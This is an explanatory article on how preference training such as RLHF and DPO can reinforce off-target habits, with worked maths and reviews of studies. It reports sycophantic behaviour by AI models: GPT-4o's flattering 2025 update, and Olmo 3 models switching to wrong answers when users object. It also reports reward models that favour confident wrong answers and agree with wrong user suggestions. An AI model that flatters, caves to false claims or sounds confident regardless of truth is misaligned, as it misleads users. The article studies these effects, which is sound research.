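# Why it is hard to know which behaviours preference training reinforces

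## Preference training and what it means to reinforce a behaviour

Preference training is a stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. A developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, has a person or another model mark the better one in each pair, and adjusts the language model to produce more responses like the better ones. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use preference training for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact, clarity or a helpful tone.

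Preference training is indirect, which makes its results hard to inspect. A preference label records which response was judged better but not why, and training usually combines all of the developer's aims into a single number. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) argue that developers therefore see little of what models learn from their data, and that models pick up habits nobody meant to reward, such as over-styled answers and flattery.

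### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which in current models are billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from what the developer wants. Together, the token probabilities determine the probability of every response $y$ to every prompt $x$. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$.

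Pretraining is the first stage and uses most of the data. The network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and the resulting model does little besides continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through the later stages, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

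In the first part of that conversion, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate example responses token by token. Preference training follows and works on whole responses. It also provides negative information, since each pair of responses includes one that the model is trained to move away from.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, so outsiders can compare the sizes of the training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining and two further rounds on raw text, followed by SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight models were pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. The version that answers without a visible chain of reasoning was then trained on about 2.2 million SFT examples and about 260,000 preference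 pairs. Commercial pipelines are more complicated. Lambert writes that by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of training, and their makers do not publish the full details.

### Where the preferences come from

In the original method, human annotators compared the responses. Lambert puts the price of one human judgement at a dollar or more, and of one from a strong model at under a cent, which helps explain why AI judges now supply many of the labels. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while machine labels are consistent and biased. A quirk of the AI judge can therefore recur throughout the dataset. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the judge model uses a written principle to choose between two responses.

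Some developers skip the comparison. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training on checklists, in which a judge model scores each response against written criteria and the score is used as the reward. A checklist makes the developer's criteria visible, but a judge still has to apply them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on medical and scientific tasks and found that changing only the judge substantially changed the quality of the trained policy.

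### From pairs to a score

When the labels come as pairs, a developer often trains a reward model on them. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. The standard way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of pairwise comparisons:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

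Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The score that the reward model gives to a response is $r_\phi(x,y)$, and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

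$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the predicted probability is one half and the loss for that pair is 0.69. A lead of two points for the chosen response brings the loss down to 0.13; a lead of two points for the rejected one pushes it up to 2.13.

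The loss depends only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to each of those scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of seven means nothing on its own. The formula also doesn't include the reasons a response was chosen. If the chosen responses are more accurate and also longer, a network can lower the loss by giving longer responses higher scores.

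### From score to policy

In reinforcement learning the policy writes its own responses, called rollouts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then makes a rollout more probable if it scored above a baseline, such as the average for the same prompt, and less probable if it scored below. The distance from the baseline is the rollout's advantage. Left unchecked, this process drifts into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. The usual objective therefore charges the policy for distance from its starting point:

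$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

The policy in training is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model. Prompts $x$ now come from the dataset and responses $y$ from the policy itself. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, so a larger $\beta$ penalises divergence from the reference policy more heavily.

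This problem has an exact solution on paper, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the starting model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward $r(x,y)$, and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response against the alternatives by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that reward multiplies existing probabilities, so the effect of a given reward depends on what the starting model was likely to write.

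Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

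$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as before. Each logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training, and the loss falls as the chosen response's logarithm rises relative to the rejected one's. The update is largest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, without rollouts, and leaves no separate reward model to examine afterwards.

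### Looking inside the network

A network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text, vary with the text. The activations at one layer mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space tend to correspond to concepts that people can name, such as formality or the French language, and researchers call these directions features.

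A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a few features at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers don't choose these features in advance, so people name them by reading the texts that activate them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect whether a concept chosen beforehand by the researcher is present in the activations.

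A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, in which they add a direction to the activations while the model writes and see whether its behaviour changes. Steering is better evidence of cause, though a large artificial change to the activations may produce effects that the network's ordinary activity does not.

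### Reinforcement as a counterfactual

A behaviour is reinforced if it is more frequent after training than it would have been without the reward signal in question. The comparison is with a training run that usually never took place. An increase in a behaviour doesn't show that the signal reinforced it, since something else may have caused the rise. Even a behaviour that becomes rarer has been reinforced if it would have become rarer still without the signal. A behaviour can be reinforced whether or not the developers meant to reward it, and if they did not, it is called an off-target behaviour.

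Without a comparison training run, it is hard to tell which part of an update reinforced a behaviour such as flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. The company believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. That is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal.

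Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) carried out such retraining for Olmo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They studied a behaviour related to flattery, in which the model answers a factual question correctly, the user objects, and the model switches to a wrong answer. They tested each model on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly, with 11 different objections. The 7-billion-weight model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and 32% after DPO.

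About half of the DPO pairs came from a shortcut called delta learning, in which a strong model writes every chosen response and a weak model writes every rejected one, with no judge comparing them. The strong model here was Qwen3-32B and the weak one was Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues measured a caving rate of 35% after training on these pairs alone, and 0.6% after training on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

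So the direction of the preference matters a great deal, and exposure to the text alone cannot explain the rise. However, the 34-point gap combines the effect of a reward with the effect of a penalty, and the SFT model's 12% is a better approximation of no signal than the result with the preferences reversed. The finding also does not hold for preference training in general. In Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose preference data came from an AI judge and a varied pool of models, the DPO stage slightly lowered the caving rate. The rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues retrained the model on responses from the two Qwen models.

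### One change in behaviour, three questions

Someone who asks why a model now flatters users or gives in to them more often may want to know what the reward favoured, which examples or updates produced the change, or what the network now computes. These questions are easy to confuse, and the Olmo case is a good reason to keep them separate.

Blank and colleagues had a judge model rate how far each response endorsed the user's stance, and found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the labels appeared to discourage sycophancy. Their explanation is that delta learning in effect rewards a response for being more typical of the strong model than of the weak one. It would therefore reinforce whatever the strong model does more often, including caving, which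 Qwen3-32B does 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 policies trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' caving rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in how often the policy caved ($R^2 = 0.76$). Larger teachers also tended to cave more, so the ratio partly reflects the gap in size, and the correlation alone cannot separate the two.

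Even if this account is right, it does not identify which pairs caused the behaviour. No pair in the data shows a model giving in to a mistaken user, and Blank and colleagues could not remove the behaviour by filtering out the most suspicious examples. The gap between the preference data and the behaviour that training reinforces is wider with reinforcement learning, because the policy generates the responses it learns from. A reward model might score flattery very highly, but training would not reinforce flattery if no rollout contained it.

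Even a complete list of the training pairs that made a model cave would not show what the network computes when it does. One model might represent the user's claim as false and give way anyway, while another might lose confidence in its own answer as soon as anyone objects, and both would score the same on the caving test. Research on activations can help distinguish such cases. Blank and colleagues cite work that found a direction with a causal effect on sycophancy, distinct from the direction for truthfulness, and separate directions for caving and for praise. The separation between caving and praise is also a reason not to treat Blank and colleagues' own result as an explanation of GPT-4o's compliments. But finding a direction does not show which labels strengthened it. The Olmo model already caved in 12% of cases before preference training, so much of the computation behind caving may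 have been in place by then.

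## How a reward strengthens whatever accompanies it

A reward can strengthen a habit that has no effect on the score. This happens whenever responses with the habit score higher, on average, than other responses to the same prompt. This follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

### The best policy and the covariance rule

The formula is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove it by solving it for the reward and putting the result into the objective for a single prompt, where the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

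$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so the objective is highest at $\pi^*$.

Now let $\lambda = 1/\beta$ and write $\pi_\lambda$ for the best policy at that value. At $\lambda = 0$ it is the reference policy, and as $\lambda$ grows the high-scoring responses take a larger share. Let $f(y)$ be any measurable property of a response, such as its word count, or a 1 if it contains an apology and a 0 if it doesn't. The derivative of $\log \pi_\lambda(y\mid x)$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r]$, and therefore

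$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[f] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\big[f\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[r])\big] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(f, r)$$

Each response gains or loses probability according to how far its reward is above or below the average, and all its properties gain or lose with it. A property $f$ therefore grows if it covaries positively with the reward, even if it isn't part of the reward. The covariance is calculated across responses to the same prompt, so a property doesn't grow merely because it is common on prompts where every answer scores well. The covariance also depends on the current policy, and its sign can change as $\lambda$ increases.

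If a property is either present or absent and occurs with frequency $p$, its covariance with reward equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the average reward of responses that have it and those that lack it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to models that endorse a belief stated in the prompt. They show that whether endorsement initially becomes more or less common depends on whether endorsing responses have the higher average reward under the starting policy. In their computational experiments, reward gaps were common, and the behaviour drifted in every configuration they tested.

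### Creature words in playful answers

Suppose the starting model can give four kinds of answer to one prompt. Without mentioning a creature, it gives a plain answer with probability 0.70 and a playful one with probability 0.24. It mentions a creature such as a goblin in a playful answer with probability 0.05 and in a plain answer with probability 0.01. This example simplifies a real case at OpenAI, whose models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. The reward is 1 for any playful answer and 0 for any plain one, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

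The formula multiplies both playful probabilities by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$ and leaves the plain ones unchanged. The weights become 0.70, 1.77, 0.37 and 0.01, which total 2.85. Creature words now appear in 13.3% of answers (0.38/2.85), up from 6.0%. Among playful answers, their share stays at 17.2% (0.05/0.29), because the weights of both kinds of playful answer grew by the same factor.

If the reward also adds 0.2 for playful answers that contain creature words, the weight of those answers grows by a factor of $e^{1.2/0.5} \approx 11.02$ instead.

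| | Starting model | Reward for playfulness only | Reward with creature bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful answers | 29.0% | 75.1% | 76.6% |
| Creature words in all answers | 6.0% | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Creature words in playful answers | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.7% |
| Creature words in plain answers | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

The overall rate of creature words at least doubles under both rewards, so we can't tell from a rise, or from its size, whether the reward favoured them. For example, creature words would appear in 15.7% of all answers either with a bonus of 0.1 or with no bonus if $\beta$ were 0.32. Only the comparison within playful answers distinguishes the two causes, because the rate there would be 20.3% with the bonus and 17.2% with no bonus and the changed $\beta$.

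That comparison is easy here because playfulness is the only other quality that affects the score. With a real reward model, someone has to guess which qualities to hold fixed. If it also gave higher scores to vivid imagery, creature words could become more common within playful answers even if they earned no bonus themselves.

In a related account of unintended learning, Bhalla and colleagues write the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept it favours, and propose to cancel the unwanted terms. This decomposition assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. But in the example, creature words mostly come with a playful tone, so they correlate with the reward even when the reward has no creature term to cancel.

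A developer who wanted to hold creature words at 6.0% would then have to penalise them. Shapira and colleagues show that a penalty on the behaviour is the correction that prevents an increase while keeping the policy as close as possible to the uncorrected one. In the example without a bonus, the penalty would have to be about 0.44 points, which would also reduce creature words among playful answers from 17.2% to 8.0%, well below their rate in the starting model.

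### From the score of a response to its tokens

Reinforcement learning doesn't compute the optimum directly. At each step it samples some responses and estimates which change in the weights would raise the expected reward fastest. Leaving out the KL penalty, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[A(y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

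Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $A(y)$ is the response's advantage. The sum appears because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The same $A(y)$ multiplies every token's contribution.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, give the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ as

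$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.187, so the advantages are about +1.60, 0, −0.53 and −1.07. (The division by $\sigma$ has side effects that can confound attempts to trace a behaviour.)

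If the best of the four responses is a clear explanation that ends with a joke about a gremlin, the joke's tokens receive the same +1.60 as the explanation's. The second response is neither reinforced nor discouraged, because its score equals the average. We can't tell from this one group whether the joke helped, hurt or made no difference.

Errors average out over many samples, as the usual defence of this crude method claims, only if they are uncorrelated with reward. Suppose we draw 10,000 answers from the starting model in the creature example and use the reward minus its mean of 0.29 as the advantage. About 600 answers contain creature words. Of these, 500 are playful and receive +0.71 each, while 100 are plain and receive −0.29 each, for a net total of +326. If creature words were unrelated to tone, only 174 of the 600 would be playful, and the total would be about zero. A larger sample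 reduces the random error in both totals but doesn't remove the correlation.

A reward can strengthen formatting in the same way. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics. They counted an answer as strictly correct only if it was right and inside the required markers. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% and use of the markers from 9.2% to 53.3%, while accuracy regardless of format changed much less. The grader needed the markers to extract an answer, so they resemble creature words with a bonus. But Du and colleagues also found stronger internal features for paragraph breaks and arithmetic operators, and weaker ones for the objects and units in the problems. Those changes might have helped the model reason or might only have accompanied extractable answers. Another 2,000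 training steps raised accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the reward's effect was not limited to the early gains in formatting.

### The same effect in DPO

DPO has no sampled groups, but it too assigns credit to whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of its loss as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

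Here $\sigma$ is again the function from the Bradley-Terry formula, and $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ is the reward implied by the policy's change since training began. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The $\sigma$ factor gives more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, and it starts at one half for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this weight could make a model degenerate.

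This weight controls how much each pair counts, but it is the same for every token in a response. If both responses open with the same words, the contributions from those words cancel. From the first difference onwards, training pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down that of every token in the rejected one, with equal strength.

Suppose a developer draws pairs of answers from the starting model in the creature example and a judge always picks the playful answer over the plain one. Creature words then appear in 17.2% of the chosen answers and 1.4% of the rejected ones. Although the judge ignored creatures, the update pushes answers that mention them up about twelve times as often as down. Delta learning, the shortcut behind half of the Olmo 3 pairs, can reinforce many habits in this way, because a strong model and a weak one differ in many habits besides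 quality.

### Finer credit for tokens and steps

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the response so far. This is the value network. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the change in the prediction when the token arrives:

$$A_t \approx V(x, y_{\le t}) - V(x, y_{<t})$$

If an answer in the creature example is already clearly playful, an accurate prediction of the reward is 1, so mentioning a goblin afterwards doesn't change it and the goblin receives no credit. Response-level credit from a single sample would have given it +0.71. If the answer instead opens with a goblin, the prediction rises from 0.29 before any text to 0.83, assuming the model's usual proportions hold after such an opening. The word receives +0.54 because this model usually continues playfully after mentioning a goblin, even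 though the reward ignores creatures.

Accurate value estimates mainly reduce noise. The average update is the same with exact values as with response-level credit, so the covariance effect remains. Even if creature words receive no credit of their own, training strengthens playful openings, and 17.2% of playful answers still contain a creature. The value network also makes errors, and it can't correct a reward that itself favours creature words, because its task is to predict that reward.

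Sampling can replace the value network. *PS-PPO* (2026) describes an earlier method that generates several continuations from the opening of a response and combines their rewards. This measures how promising the opening is for the current policy, but it requires more generation and has the same limitation.

With step-level rewards, a separate scorer rates each step of a solution, so a faulty step in a successful answer can receive a low score. This narrows the search for what helped from a whole response to a few lines. However, the tokens within a step may still share one score, and the scorer can give high scores to steps that only look careful. The method also suits mathematics better than conversation, where it is often unclear what would count as a step towards a quality such as tact.

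### Where learning concentrates

The same advantage affects some tokens more than others. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities. For a token written with probability $p$, the gradient on its raw score is $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage. With an advantage of 1.60, the gradient is 0.016 for a token that had a probability of 0.99 and 1.44 for one at 0.10. Training therefore has little immediate effect on tokens the model was already almost certain to write.

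Researchers measure this uncertainty by entropy, $H_t = -\sum_v p_v\log p_v$, where $v$ runs over the possible next tokens. Entropy is near zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when many are plausible. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) gives a mathematical bound that rules out large average reward-related shifts at low-entropy positions. Intuitively, if the model writes the same token in good and bad responses, that token can't be used to distinguish them. A token may matter where entropy is high, but high entropy alone doesn't show that it does.

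Most experiments on this subject use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-8B. About half had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. They then trained models of three sizes while discarding the gradient from the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. For the 32-billion-weight model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 66.6% when training used all tokens and 70.7% when it used only the remaining fifth. For the 14-billion-weight model, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and for the 8-billion-weight model the results were nearly equal, at 53.7% and 54.2%. Training on only the low-entropy 80% did much worse.

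Sang and colleagues matched full GRPO on Qwen3-8B with a random half of the tokens. This need not contradict Wang and colleagues' result, because Sang and colleagues gave each selected token double weight, so on average their update equals the full one. Wang and colleagues dropped the other tokens entirely. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (2026) provides a better control by comparing high-entropy tokens with random selections of the same size. The high-entropy tokens did clearly better in text-only reasoning, especially when the selection was small, but their advantage was much weaker in reasoning about images.

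Comparing a trained model with the original can also show where training changed its choices. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B and trained versions of it at each position in the trained versions' responses. With SimpleRL, a GRPO recipe with relatively tight limits on change, the probabilities were almost the same at more than 98% of positions. With DAPO, a looser variant without a KL penalty, they were almost the same at more than 83%.

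The team then tested whether the few changed positions mattered. They had the original model solve problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and substituted the SimpleRL model's choices where the two diverged. With about 38 effective substitutions per response, under 4% of the tokens, accuracy rose from 8% to roughly 25%, matching the trained model. Putting about 29 of the original model's choices into the trained model's solutions erased the gain. Many of the substituted words looked interchangeable to a human reader, so a change of wording that seems harmless may still matter.

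*Sparse but Critical* also found that SimpleRL mostly changed positions where the original model's entropy was high, but DAPO changed some where it was low as well. At the changed positions, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three.

Researchers agree less on what high-entropy tokens do. Wang and colleagues call them forks, because words such as "however" and "suppose" had high average entropy and seem to set the direction of an argument. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most planning tokens have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were largely items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while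 words like "Wait" and "Perhaps" were among the least probable tokens. The measurements may explain part of the conflict, since Wang and colleagues ranked frequent words by their average entropy.

Entropy can also be high where the choice of token matters little. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns similar probabilities to "company" and "company's". It proposes substituting a token, generating several continuations and checking whether the outcome changes. This tests the token's effect directly but takes far more computation than measuring entropy. Giving extra weight to uncertain positions is also risky because the tokens sampled there are often improbable, and *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) warns that overemphasising improbable tokens can destabilise training.

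These results are suggestive at best for preference training, because a checked answer in mathematics is a very different signal from a judgement of tone. But they give little reason to expect incidental habits to escape reinforcement. Many different words could usually fit in a metaphor or joke, so a word for a creature is likely to appear at the kind of position where an update has the most effect.

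### Where the formula stops applying

The proof by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that a policy can freely adjust the probability of each response to each prompt separately. Under that assumption, the share of creature words among playful answers stays at exactly 17.2% unless the reward treats playful answers with and without them differently. In actual training, the share can change even without such a difference. Even if the model had just four answers, each with one adjustable raw score, ordinary gradient steps would at first favour the common playful answer over the rarer one with a creature. Creature words would become more common overall, but their share of playful answers would dip below 17.2%. A small shift in that share is therefore weak evidence about the reward.

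Training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and some recipes omit the KL penalty that defines that optimum. Wang et al. and Sang et al. both left it out. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, so without the penalty, the size of the change depends on when training ends and how tightly each update is limited.

The largest departure from the formula comes from shared weights. If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, the reward cancels in the formula and the best policy for that prompt is the starting one. But a real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes creature words more likely in playful answers to one prompt can also make them more likely in answers to another, where no reward favoured them or anything that came with them.

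## What can be read from the reward model

A habit may spread because the reward model favours it, or because it accompanies something the reward model favours. One way to tell the two apart is to examine the reward model. Anyone with its weights can use it to score as many texts as they like. Outside researchers can't do this with the reward models behind most commercial assistants, so they work on open ones, which are usually smaller.

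### Why the labels fit more than one reward

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so we can add any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to the reward without changing any comparison. The best policy doesn't change either. In the formula for $\pi^*$, adding $c(x)$ multiplies every response's weight and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels.

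A more serious ambiguity arises when two qualities always occur together. Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer is one unit longer and one unit more accurate than the rejected one, and that the reward is $r = w_1 \cdot \text{length} + w_2 \cdot \text{accuracy}$. The chosen answer then leads by $w_1 + w_2$. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.31, as does (2, −1), which penalises accuracy. Their predictions differ only on pairs that separate the two qualities. If one answer is a unit longer but a unit less accurate than another, its lead is $w_1 - w_2$, and the predicted chance that a judge picks it is 73%, 27% or 50% under the first three sets of weights, respectively.

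Where the preference data fit more than one way of scoring answers, the network's starting weights may determine which one the reward model learns, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten public reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. Each reward model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

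Public reward models also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama and Gemma models with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. They found the same difference in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. So someone who studied only the preference data would miss part of what the reward model favours.

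### Editing one property at a time

Researchers can create the missing comparisons by editing a response so that only one property changes. The change in score then estimates that property's effect, and $c(x)$ cancels because the prompt is the same.

Length is the oldest example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews earlier work, reports a 2024 finding that RLHF greatly amplified a slight tilt towards long answers in the preference data. Developers have since tried to remove this bias. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested for remaining length bias in five reward models: three recent ones from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network. They had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics questions from an average of 171 words to 477. They then checked how often the original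 and padded versions each outscored an incorrect answer of ordinary length.

The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and too often scored concise wrong answers above padded correct ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

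A simple correlation would not have revealed the overcorrection. On RewardBench 2, a varied set of test questions, one of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Llama-8B, still scored longer answers higher (rank correlation 0.27), perhaps because they were also better. The covariance effect depends instead on the correlation between score and length among the policy's own answers to one prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt, this correlation averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models.

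Hedging had a clearer effect. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding confident whether or not it was right.

To measure agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions where the reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model scored the suggestion highest.

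| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion | Agreement with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

These effects are large, because every reward model would have been right on all of its questions without a suggestion. The DeBERTa result is harder to interpret. A correct suggestion also made DeBERTa miss about 40% of the answers it had previously got right, so some of its apparent agreement may just be disturbance from the extra text.

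The effects of writing style were smaller. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, compared with the others, and correlated this with the scores. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Unlike the tests of hedging and agreement, this one involved no edits, so a style may have scored well because better answers happened to be written in it.

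An edit meant to change one property of an answer may change others. A language model that pads an answer by 300 words may also introduce a mistake or bury the result. Correcting for one property can also shift the reward model's bias to another. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a correction for length is most likely to interact with sycophancy and expressed confidence.

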